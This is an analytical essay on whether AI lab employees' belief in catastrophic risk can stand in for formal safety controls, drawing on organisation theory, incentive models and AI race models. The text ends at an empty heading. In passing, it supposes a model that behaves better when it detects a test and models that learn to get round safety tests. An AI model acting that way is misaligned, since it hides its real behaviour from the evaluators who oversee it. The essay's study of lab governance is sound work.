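# Can staff belief in AI risk replace formal safety controls at AI companies?

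## The claim and what it would take for it to be true

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Some of them employ many people who think the technology they are building could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and Anthropic is the clearest case. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. They left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leadership did not take safety seriously enough, according to former staff who spoke to Nolan for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

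A company whose staff worry about AI risk probably needs less oversight, in some sense, than one whose staff are indifferent to it. It is hard to say how much less, and which kinds of oversight such a company could give up.

### Belief and control

Staff belief is the sincere conviction among a lab's employees that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Joe Benton, who worked on Anthropic's safety team until late August 2026, holds a strong form of this belief. He wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any person. This belief can lead a researcher to spend an extra week on a test that nobody asked her to run, or an engineer to tell his manager that a launch date makes him uneasy.

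A formal safety control is a written rule, independent reviewer, audit or hard stop that binds people regardless of what they believe. A lab might forbid the release of any model that has not passed a named test, or require the signature of a reviewer who has no stake in the project. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties safeguards to the capabilities of its models, is a formal control. So is its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has no financial stake in the company and elects the board together with the stockholders, according to Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on*. The researcher's extra week depends on her being at work, alert and still worried, but the reviewer's signature is required even when she isn't.

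Many large companies organize such controls using the three lines model, whose standard text is published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA 2020). The lines are roles, which need not match departments. People in first-line roles make and deliver the product and manage its risks. People in second-line roles provide risk expertise and monitor and challenge the first line, but they are part of management and so never fully independent of it. Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of both, makes no management decisions and answers to the governing body, usually the board of directors. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett 2022) applies the model to AI companies, with research leads and product managers in the first line, a risk team and the legal and compliance team in the second, and an internal audit team in the third. *Frontier AI developers need an internal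 audit function* (2023) explains why a board would want an internal audit team. The chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells the board how far it can trust that report.

Schuett observed that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management, and he would mostly avoid giving them second-line duties. A lab can therefore employ many safety researchers and still have nobody whose job is to challenge the people running its projects. Schuett also found no high-quality study showing that the three lines model reduces risk. Its critics complain that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show, and that several layers of responsibility can leave everyone assuming that somebody else is in charge. It is therefore fairer to compare belief with controls as companies actually run them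 than with a perfect audit, though nobody has measured very well how effective those controls are.

### Three strengths of the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that a lab whose staff sincerely fear catastrophe can do without independent reviewers, binding stop rules and outside audits. A more modest version is that such a lab still needs some controls, but fewer than a lab whose staff are indifferent. The weakest version is that belief and controls complement each other, so controls work better when the people using them care about the risk, and belief does more good when staff can act on it through controls.

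Invented numbers can illustrate the difference between a substitute and a complement. Suppose a careless team makes 40 dangerous mistakes a year and a worried team makes 10. A reviewer who catches half of all mistakes stops 20 in the careless team and 5 in the worried one. Belief has made her less useful, and the lab might reasonably spend her salary on something else. But reviewers depend on what people show them. Suppose instead that the careless team hides its work, so she catches one mistake in ten, while the worried team shows her everything and she catches eight in ten. Belief then makes her more useful, because she stops 8 mistakes in the worried team and 4 in the careless one.

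Both effects can operate in the same company, and which is larger is an empirical question. If belief mainly complements formal controls, a lab with committed staff has more reason to pay for reviewers than its rivals do. People tend to infer roughly the opposite when they hear that a lab's staff are committed.

### Who says what

No frontier lab appears to have explicitly argued in public that its employees' fear of AI can replace formal safety controls. The closest claim came from Elon Musk, the head of xAI, in February 2026, when he answered critics after the members of xAI's safety team had left. He said that safety teams are powerless and fake and serve to reassure outsiders, and that at xAI "everyone's job is safety". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, summarized the exchange in his blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*.

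This is a real argument for doing without one kind of control, a separate safety team. However, it rests on shared duty, and Musk did not claim that xAI's engineers worry about AI. Some people who worked there dispute even the shared duty. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes one former employee as saying that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that another, the engineer Devin Kim, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. The first account is anonymous and the second is one side of a legal dispute, so neither is strong evidence. Still, they describe a weakness one would expect when everyone shares responsibility for safety, which is that no particular person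 may have the job of halting unsafe work.

Anthropic mostly implies the claim by appealing to trust. Its page for job applicants, *Shape how AI meets the world*, describes "a high-trust, low-ego organization" and calls the mission the final arbiter of the company's decisions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure that Anthropic's culture is good. He said that with 2,500 employees he could no longer be directly involved in every training run and launch, so he worked on keeping people convinced that the company was sincere about its mission and that their colleagues were there for the right reasons. He speaks to the whole company for an hour every two weeks, and said he can be frank because "we try to hire people that we trust".

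The substitution claim here is narrow, in that culture is meant to do some of what the chief executive's own attention did when the company was small. Amodei did not say in that answer that culture could also do the work of an auditor or a stop rule. A listener could easily conclude that it can, and the company's public language does little to discourage this. Speaking at the stock exchange in November 2026, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, gave its "safety-first" culture as the main reason it was unlike other technology companies. Mission-driven self-governance means relying on stated purpose, hiring and shared values to restrain a company, in place of outside or independent checks. A company can come to rely on it without anyone ever having to defend it.

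In the same month as the podcast, Anthropic dropped from its RSP a pledge to stop training models past a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covers both events. The decision offered something of a test, because if the company thought that its culture made the pledge unnecessary, it had reason to say so then. It instead cited competitive pressure and the lack of regulation.

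When Anthropic's leaders talk about checks directly, they ask for more of them. Its co-founder Jack Clark complained in September 2026 that "We don't have a third party that can validate what we're saying", in WYSO's interview *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026). That month Amodei called on the top AI companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to their models and training. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, thought his proposals relatively toothless and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its development. That may be right, but the call for outside evaluators is still hard to reconcile with the view that a company's own staff are a sufficient check.

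Among outside writers, Mowshowitz comes closest to giving belief a large role. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on thezvi, he writes that Anthropic has a relatively strong but still inadequate safety culture. He thinks the company could probably manage AI safety if it mainly takes operational excellence and people who care. If the problems go well beyond that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone. On this view, how much a company can rely on staff belief depends on how hard the technical problem is, which nobody yet knows.

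Schuett holds the complement view. He considered the objection that able and willing staff matter much more than any organizational model, and replied that both are necessary and neither is sufficient alone.

The most detailed case for formal structure inside a lab is a legal one. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, published in the legal outlet Lawfare, Caputo (2024) examined how OpenAI handled dangerous capabilities at the time. A Preparedness Team tested models and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to take a case to the company's leadership and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. Membership rotated every year, and the rules did not protect members from removal. The board therefore relied on the chief executive's appointees for the information it needed to check the chief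 executive.

Caputo's remedy borrows from American independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve, which Congress does not fund and whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms. He wants safety units that report directly to the board, with members whom the chief executive cannot simply remove, appointments that the board must ratify, and funding that does not depend on the company's growth. He accepts that this would slow decisions down, and he thinks government regulation would still be necessary. He worries that even committed safety staff will have little influence if they can lose their jobs for standing up to the chief executive. He also attributes the independence of such agencies partly to "a culture of professional mission", so staff belief still has a role in his proposal, with legal protection.

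In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) go further and call for an oversight body that can bind the company, choose its own members and keep its funding when it gives an unwelcome answer. Both sit on the independent body that Meta set up in 2019 to oversee its platforms.

### Five conditions

Staff belief in AI risk could replace a formal control only if it did five things that a working control does. A working control covers everyone, stops people from taking certain actions, and stays in force until somebody openly changes it. It can also catch mistakes made by well-meaning people, and it leaves a record that an outsider can inspect.

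1. The belief must be widely shared, above all among the people who take the decisions. If four of five flatmates always lock the front door, the flat is about as safe as the fifth one makes it. A reviewer's signature covers the engineer who thinks that the danger is science fiction. Staff belief, by definition, does not.

2. It must lead to restraint. A driver who is frightened of the lorry beside him may put his foot down to get past it, and his fear is perfectly sincere. The equivalent at a lab is the less-careful-rival argument, the reasoning that a cautious lab must stay ahead because a less careful one would otherwise lead. Benton thinks that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. The statement in Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first.

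3. It must survive money and growth. A family restaurant that throws out yesterday's fish may find the habit harder to keep with twenty branches and a bank loan. Anthropic had 2,500 employees when Amodei gave his interview in February 2026 and more than 5,000 by late November. On those figures about half of the staff, at least, had been there for less than ten months. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to hold on to its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision.

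4. It must catch honest mistakes. A loving parent can misread the label on a medicine bottle at three in the morning, and loving the child more does not make the print any larger. Schuett gives the office version, in which two teams each assume that the other has a risk covered. Worry may make people look harder. It does not give them a second pair of eyes, and it does not tell them which of their assumptions is wrong.

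5. Outsiders must be able to check it. The seller of a used car may be entirely honest, but the buyer still pays a mechanic to look underneath, because an honest seller and a good liar sound alike. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, anyone could compare the old policy with the new one. If its employees had quietly become less worried that month, no document would have recorded it.

The fifth condition is the only one a lab could fail and still be safe. But the lab would have no way to give the public, a regulator or a rival good reason to rely on that safety. This matters because most of the people who would bear the harm are not employees.

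Belief can fully replace formal controls only if all five conditions hold together when a lab makes an actual decision. Partial substitution requires less, depending on which control the lab wants to remove. Without a binding stop rule, staff must show restraint even after a delay becomes expensive. Without a second reviewer, they must find their own errors, and without outside auditors, everyone else must trust the lab's own account. Belief may still be a useful complement to formal controls if only some of the staff care enough to tell a reviewer the truth.

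## Theory in favour: when shared purpose can do the work of supervision

A company supervises its employees because their goals may differ from its own and because it can't always see what they are doing. If they already share the company's goals, some of that supervision is a waste of money. Organization theorists and economists developed this idea long before frontier AI labs existed, and their work is the best theoretical case for relying on staff belief. They wrote mostly about hospitals, schools, builders and sales forces, so applying their work to AI safety is an inference, though a reasonable one.

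### Clan control

In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), the management scholar William Ouchi started from a puzzle about staffing at a parts distributor. The purchasing department had a staff of 22, who bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouses only had to store the items and send them out, yet they needed about 1,400 people, including 150 managers. Purchasing could manage with so few people because they could judge a fair price from competing bids. The warehouses had no such prices to go by, so foremen watched the workers and checked their work against written rules.

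The foremen were harder to supervise than the workers, because their job was subtler than picking items off a shelf. A manager could deal with this by promoting only people deeply committed to the firm's objectives, and then skipping much of the auditing. Ouchi called this clan control. An organization chooses and trains people until their aims largely match its own, and then relies on them to act on those aims. Hospitals do something similar. Nobody can say how much of a patient's recovery is due to a particular nurse, so medical training includes years of teaching values as well as skills.

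Whether an organization needs clan control depends on whether its managers know which steps produce a good result and whether they can measure the result. The last column of this table adds comparable work at a frontier lab to Ouchi's four examples.

| Do managers know which steps work? | Can they measure the result? | Example | Suitable control | Comparable work at a lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Tin can factory | Watch the steps | Confirming that staff ran a required test |
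| No | Yes | Fashion boutique | Measure the results | Raising a model's score on a coding benchmark |
| Yes | Yes | Apollo moon programme | Either, but watch every step if failure costs too much | Restoring a service from a backup |
| No | No | Research laboratory | Clan control | Looking for unknown ways in which a model could deceive people |

In a research laboratory, nobody can write down the steps that lead to a discovery, and people may take ten to fifty years to recognise its value. Ouchi thought companies in this position had little choice but to recruit a few people with the right training and values, and to maintain those values through seminars, conferences and publication.

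Much safety research is hard to judge by its results. Suppose a researcher spends three months looking for signs that a model deceives its users and finds none. Her manager can't tell from this whether she searched well and the model is honest, or searched poorly and missed the deception. The manager could require her to run forty named tests, but those would cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of. A researcher who is really worried is more likely to think of a test that isn't on the list.

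Shared values can also cover cases that no rule foresaw. Ouchi (1980), in *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans*, pointed out that bureaucracies write rules for routine decisions and send the exceptions up to managers, who cannot cope when there are too many. Someone who has absorbed the organization's outlook can often work out the right decision without asking. This should be useful at a lab, where the next model may do things the last one couldn't, and Ouchi listed fast-growing technologies among the settings that might suit clan control.

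The 1980 paper comes close to the strongest version of the substitution claim. Ouchi wrote that if all the members of an organization share its goals, auditing their performance is unnecessary "except for educational purposes", because nobody will try to depart from those goals. However, he thought such common values were relatively rare in formal organizations. He also warned that opportunists do particular damage in a clan, which has no close auditing to catch them.

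Clans also have trouble with growth. A newcomer can take years to learn an organization's unwritten traditions, which is a problem for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Ouchi compared the clan to a salmon, a beautiful species that needs uncommon conditions, and bureaucracy to a catfish, which is clumsy and ugly but can live almost anywhere. He also thought that a clan could drift far off course before anyone corrected it, because its members evaluate each other slowly and indirectly.

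The Apollo example weakens the case for using this theory against release checks. Ouchi said that managers could have controlled the programme either by its results or by its steps. He thought they would clearly choose the steps, with hundreds of ground controllers watching, because even one failure would be too serious. Releasing a dangerous model could also be a failure that a lab cannot accept even once. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can list every step that makes a model safe, but a lab can list some, such as running a test, securing the model's files and getting a signature. Checking these is more like inspecting a tin can factory than running a research laboratory. The theory therefore gives labs good reason to let committed researchers decide what to investigate, but much less reason to drop the check before release.

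It is also unclear how well the theory explains organizations that seem to run on shared values. Alvesson's *Transaction costs, clans and corporate culture* discusses case studies that seem to involve mechanisms other than the savings Ouchi described. A lab with a strong culture might do well for reasons that have little to do with needing fewer audits.

### Why measuring people can make them worse

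If a lab can measure only part of its safety work, rewarding that part can backfire. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. Teachers can also cheat. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her classes the answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

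In their simplest model, a builder remodelling a house divides his attention between careful work, *t*₁, which nobody can measure, and finishing on time, *t*₂, which the homeowner can measure at least roughly. An hour of either tires him equally. He doesn't mind working up to a point, so he will do a reasonable amount for a fixed wage. The job is worth nothing to the homeowner if *t*₁ is zero.

Suppose the homeowner pays the builder α*x* + β, where *x* is the measure of timeliness, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed sum. If α is positive, only time spent on finishing early earns the builder more, so he spends none on careful work and the house is ruined. If α is zero, he has no reason to prefer either kind of work and is happy to divide his time as the homeowner asks. The best contract of this form is therefore a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind taking financial risks.

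This result is extreme because the two kinds of work compete completely for the builder's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that a bonus makes more sense when doing one task makes the other easier. The general lesson still seems right, and it applies to a lab that pays its safety team for each completed evaluation. The team would probably complete more evaluations, many of them shallow. A release test can have a similar effect if a team's standing depends on passing it, since people may work on passing and neglect the danger the test was meant to detect.

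If the employee and the employer have the same objective, the right bonus rate in the model is also zero, since the employee will do what the employer wants anyway. This is the purest theoretical case for relying on belief, but it is an argument only against bonuses. A stop rule, which forbids a release until someone has finished an investigation, doesn't pay anyone to investigate quickly.

The same paper contains some support for formal controls. Holmstrom and Milgrom advised employers who can't measure the important part of a job to restrict the employee's other activities, because they can't use pay to draw attention back to the important part. They thought the rigid rules people complain about in bureaucracies might be a sensible response to this problem. They cited evidence that electronics firms tended to use their own sales staff rather than independent agents where each person's sales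 were hard to measure. One explanation is that a firm can more easily stop its own employees from selling other companies' products.

They also found that an employer who can divide up the work freely should give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the tasks that are hard to measure to another. The employer can then reward the first person strongly without distracting the second. This counts against Musk's arrangement at xAI, in which safety is everyone's job. An engineer who is responsible for both a launch date and the safety of the launch is in much the same position as the builder. An engineer writing code still has to be careful, even if a colleague works on safety, but a lab can at least avoid rewarding the people who investigate a model for shipping it.

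### Employees who share the mission

Public services and charities often employ people who care about the work itself. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2005) studied organizations like these, which put a mission ahead of profit and have many staff who believe in it. They called such staff motivated agents. When an organization and its staff share a mission, the organization has less need for high-powered incentives, meaning pay that depends heavily on results.

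The argument depends on staff and leaders having the same goals, and employees can be very worried about AI without sharing their employer's goals. A researcher who fears a catastrophe is a good match for a lab whose leaders want to spend the time and money needed to avoid one. If the leaders mainly want to launch before a competitor, her fear makes her a worse match, and they may need to supervise her more closely to complete the launch. Besley and Ghatak also warned that good matching can entrench bureaucratic conservatism. This could help a safety team resist pressure to relax its standards, but it would be harmful if the team kept using an old test after models had learned to get round it.

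In *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, Besley and Ghatak (2016) later looked at where the motivation comes from. They modelled firms with two workers each, some of them motivated and others selfish. A motivated worker gets some satisfaction from making an effort, but the firm produces nothing unless both workers make one. Safety work can have the same structure. One engineer may test a model carefully, but this does little good if a colleague has left the model open to thieves. They also let motivation change over time through socialization, and considered how migration affects it. A lab that relies on belief would have to keep replenishing it as people come and go.

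### A small model of care

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows what belief can and can't do when a company also rewards speed. An employee chooses how much care to take, *c*. She cares about safety to degree *w*, and monitoring adds pressure *m* to be careful. Every unit of care also costs her *r* in lost rewards for speed, which might be a bonus, a promotion or her manager's good opinion. Care becomes more tiring the more of it she takes, so there is also an effort cost of *c*²/2. She chooses *c* to maximize

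*wc* + *mc* − *rc* − *c*²/2.

One more unit of care gains her *w* + *m* − *r* and costs her *c* in effort. She stops where the two are equal, which gives

*c* = *w* + *m* − *r*,

or no care at all if the right-hand side is negative.

Suppose she is quite worried, with *w* = 0.7, nobody monitors her, and the reward for speed is 0.2. Her care is then 0.5. Now a competitor announces a new model, and her company raises the reward for speed to 0.6. Her care falls to 0.1, although she is as worried as before and could truthfully give the same answer as last year in a survey about her fear of a catastrophe. Monitoring of 0.4 would bring her care back to 0.5. To get the same result from belief alone, *w* would have to rise to 1.1.

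An employee who is indifferent to safety (*w* = 0) needs monitoring of 0.7 to take the same care when the reward for speed is 0.2, and 1.1 when it is 0.6. The worried employee always needs 0.7 less. This supports the claim that a lab with worried staff needs fewer controls than one without them. But whether it needs any controls at all also depends on how much it rewards speed, so it can't be judged from staff beliefs alone.

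The company could also lower the reward for speed back to 0.2, which works as well as the monitoring and is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom would recommend. This may be difficult if staff own shares in the company, because some of the reward then comes from investors rather than managers.

Monitoring may also reduce the concern it is supposed to support. Ouchi thought that obvious monitoring tends to offend people's sense of autonomy, so they merely comply and then need even closer supervision. If each unit of monitoring took away half a unit of concern, monitoring of 0.4 would raise the employee's care only to 0.3, and the company would need 0.8 to get back to 0.5. If each unit took away more than one unit of concern, monitoring would make her less careful. Experiments can test whether monitoring reduces concern in people who already care.

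The formula adds *w* and *m*, so it treats belief and monitoring as substitutes. It leaves out the possibility that monitoring works better on worried staff because they hide less.

The model also leaves out honest error. In its formula, monitoring only makes the employee try harder, whereas a real reviewer might notice that the employee is running the wrong test. The model therefore understates how useful the reviewer is.

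Another omission is disagreement about what the mission requires. Suppose two colleagues both have *w* = 0.7. One thinks safety means delaying a release for a month, and the other thinks it means releasing now so that outside researchers can start finding problems. More concern would only make each push harder for their own plan. A written rule at least settles what they will do, though the decision may be a bad one.

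Harm to outsiders is missing too. Care of 0.5 is the best choice for the employee, given her feelings and rewards, and may satisfy her employer, but the people who would suffer in an accident might reasonably want 0.9. Ouchi's theory and the economic models have a similar gap. They are mostly about how an organization can get what it wants from its staff at the lowest cost, so by their standard a lab whose employees were all devoted to a reckless project would be very well run.

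## Theory against: why a company of worried people may still take the risk

An employee who fears AI may conclude that the safest thing she can do is help her own lab build it first. She then has as much reason to hurry as a colleague who only wants the company to win, so her worry may not make her more careful.

### The less-careful-rival argument

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a company that fears AI would build it. It argues that safety researchers need access to very capable models, because many of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. If a lab held back too much, its safety researchers would be studying systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic also admitted that research done for safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology.

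Anthropic compares itself with rivals more plainly in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character the company wants its models to have. It calls its position "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave that ground to developers who care less about safety. Anthropic also considers commercial success central to its mission, because success lets it do research on frontier models and influence policy and industry norms.

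The whole argument has four steps:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI fairly soon, whatever one lab does.
2. Some labs are more careful than others, and the lab in front has the most influence over how dangerous the technology is.
3. If a careful lab slows down, the lead passes to whoever is next. Critics who try to shame AI companies into slowing down will mostly slow the ones whose staff can feel shame.
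4. A careful lab should therefore stay in front and use its lead to make the technology safer.

People who think AI could kill everyone can accept all four steps without being greedy or dishonest. Matuschak was unpersuaded in *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay. He pointed out that the company's founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to speed up, and thought any claim that they would resist needed much more justification. He also complained that Anthropic hadn't discussed how its actions would affect other labs. That effect matters a lot, as some invented numbers can show.

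### Two labs that both believe it

Imagine two labs whose staff want only to avoid a catastrophe. Each lab thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if it leads and 20% if the other does. They have even odds of leading, so each puts the overall risk at 15%.

One lab then speeds up by cutting some of its tests. Its odds of leading rise to 70%, and the rush adds one percentage point to the risk whoever leads, which makes 11% and 21%. By its own estimate, the overall risk is now

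0.7 × 11% + 0.3 × 21% = 14%.

The lab has cut corners, and as far as its staff can tell, this has made the world safer. The other lab now has only a 30% chance of leading, so it puts the overall risk at 18%. If it speeds up too, the odds return to even, but the risk from each lab is two points higher than at the start, and both labs put the overall risk at 17%.

| Risk of catastrophe, as the lab sees it | Rival keeps its pace | Rival speeds up |
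|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps its pace | 15% | 18% |
| Lab speeds up | 14% | 17% |

Each lab does better by speeding up, whatever the other does. Both therefore speed up and end up with a 17% risk, although both would have preferred 15%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off, and it arises here even though both labs care only about safety.

Making the staff more frightened doesn't necessarily help. If they thought both risks were twice as high, at 20% and 40%, the overall risk would be 30% if their company kept pace and 27% if it alone sped up. Speeding up would then reduce the risk by three percentage points instead of one, because the benefit comes from the difference in risk between the labs, which has doubled.

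At most one of the two labs can be right that it is the safer one. Suppose they are equally careful, and the true risk is 15% whichever leads. If only one lab speeds up, it raises the risk to 16%, while its staff believe they have lowered it to 14%.

If a stop rule bound both labs, the risk would stay at 15%. If it bound only one and the rival sped up, staff at the restricted lab would estimate the risk at 18% and think dropping the rule would lower it to 17%. They might sincerely want to drop it, though they would also have good reason to support a rule that bound everyone. Anthropic did cite competitive pressure when it gave up its pledge to stop training.

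*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the example, suppose the rival would have kept its pace if left alone. Speeding up then leads to a 14% risk if the rival doesn't respond and a 17% risk if it does, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a response is below one in three. A lab that thinks its rival is reckless will probably assume the rival will speed up anyway, and so may not ask whether its own behaviour is part of the reason.

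A lab also can't learn whether a 14% risk is acceptable by comparing itself with rivals. Before the first nuclear test, some scientists had worried that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and Saunders argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high. The lab that speeds up alone in the example is, by its own estimate, taking part in something 140 times as risky as that, and it can still consider itself more cautious than its rivals.

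### What racing models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race formally. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

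Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and *μ*. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and that all of them choose the same *s*. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and its AI would now be more dangerous in those cases, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

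*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

and teams choose complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*.

With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Adding a third team raises it to 67%. People worried about AI risk helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in turn, and in this model each new team would have made the race more dangerous. But every team in the model has the same level of safety, so the model can't show whether an unusually careful newcomer would do more good than harm.

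If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and the risk disappears. The model measures enmity on a scale from disaster to the team's own success, so a team that dreads disaster enough will see little difference between its own success and a rival's. In that case, staff fear of the technology leads to restraint. The two labs in the earlier example behave differently because each fears the other's AI more than its own. Whether worried staff hold back may depend on which fear is stronger, and a survey question about only how likely they think a catastrophe is would not reveal that.

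Armstrong and his co-authors also found that knowing about capabilities can raise the risk. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or every team's. *Information Hazards in AI Races* qualifies this finding, because teams may compete less if they discover they are far apart and cut more corners if they discover they are close.

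In the 2013 model, teams choose once and can't respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low enough, they race. At intermediate levels, racing and holding back can each be stable, so a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the risk is high enough, racing is no longer stable and self-interest alone makes the firms hold back, though a leader may still go some way past the safe level before it pauses.

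Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also cared about the harm to society. Worried staff could therefore help here too. But holding back is harder if firms can hide what they have built until they release it, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Sincere staff at one lab can't do much about this, since the rival can't tell that they are sincere, but outside evaluators with access to unreleased models might be able to help.

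*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't affect whether a lab moves first. A lab would lose the same amount whether it or a rival caused the catastrophe, so the loss cancels out when the lab compares moving first with moving second. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing 1,000 whichever lab goes first. Raising the loss to a million doesn't change the comparison, so the lab decides based on its fear of being beaten. This argument holds only if somebody will take the risk anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause can reduce the risk, so the loss doesn't cancel out.

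*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts: discounting of the future, the hazard each lab imposes on others, and the contest to be first. Staff who care about strangers should weaken the pressure that comes from ignoring harm to others. It is much less clear that they would weaken the contest, particularly if they think their lab protects people by winning it.

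There is a little experimental evidence that competition makes people take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing when the game would end. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe development. The planned comparison between higher and lower levels of risk did not show an effect on their choices, and neither did the measure of participants' own attitudes to risk. This is only weak evidence about labs, because people playing a game are a poor stand-in for researchers who have worried about extinction for years.

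### How a company can act against its staff's wishes

In these models a lab is a single decision-maker, but a real company has thousands of employees and may take a risk that nearly all of them oppose. In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, the alignment researcher Vojta Kovarik (2025) imagined a company that must choose between an option with a 10% chance of destroying the world and no benefits, and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. From a purely financial point of view, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy, since either leaves the company worth nothing. A company that followed only its financial interests would therefore risk destroying the world, because a 10% chance of losing everything is better than a certain loss of a fifth.

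Employees would presumably prefer to lose the market share, but Kovarik described several ways the company might gamble anyway. One is to offer salaries large enough to overcome people's reluctance. Another is selective hiring. If estimates of the danger vary and only people with low estimates take the job, everyone at the company will sincerely believe the gamble is acceptable.

Selection of this kind could also produce the beliefs in the two-lab example. Suppose both labs are equally careful, but applicants can't easily tell. A third of them think lab A is safer, a third think lab B is, and the rest see no difference. If people who care about safety join the lab they think is safer, both labs will fill up with employees who sincerely believe the other lab is more dangerous, even if neither lab has misled anyone.

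A company can also split information between teams. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release because it can break into computers, its filters are easy to get round, and it behaves better when it detects a test. If three teams each know one of these facts and rarely talk, each may think the problem is manageable. Kovarik thought a company could do this deliberately, but expected most such mechanisms to arise without anyone planning them.

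The difficulty of acting together may matter more. Suppose a project needs ten engineers and all ten want to stop it. If one refuses, the company replaces her and the project continues. The project stops if all ten refuse at once, but none of them can count on the other nine. Kovarik pointed out that even one refusal delays the company and probably leaves it with a less skilled worker, and he advised people not to comply with things they oppose. A rule that lets one reviewer halt the project would make stopping it much easier, because she wouldn't have to organize a strike.

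Kovarik offered these mechanisms as possibilities and said he didn't know how much each one matters, or even whether together they make companies less responsible. A commenter called leogao, who works at OpenAI, replied to his post with some guesses. Leogao called selective hiring "very real", saying that many people who fear extinction refuse to join OpenAI and others leave because of the stress. Leogao thought compartmentalization probably mattered less, because teams in large companies tend not to talk to each other anyway, and talking wouldn't change many minds. Leogao also said that OpenAI had very rarely fired anyone for caring about extinction, but that alignment projects got far more support if they also improved a model's capabilities or prevented an embarrassing failure in a current product. If that is right, a company can steer worried researchers towards commercially useful work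 without arguing with them about risk.

Another commenter thought Kovarik had left out something at least as important. Many employees believe that keeping their company solvent makes a catastrophe less likely, because a leading lab can push for good policies and show its competitors that some precautions are cheap. A company doesn't need to override employees who believe this. In Kovarik's example, these employees should prefer the gamble if losing the market share would raise the risk of catastrophe by more than ten percentage points. The commenter found this reasoning sensible for people who know that their company will use its power well, but worried that people at so many companies believe this about their own.

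### When the argument is sound

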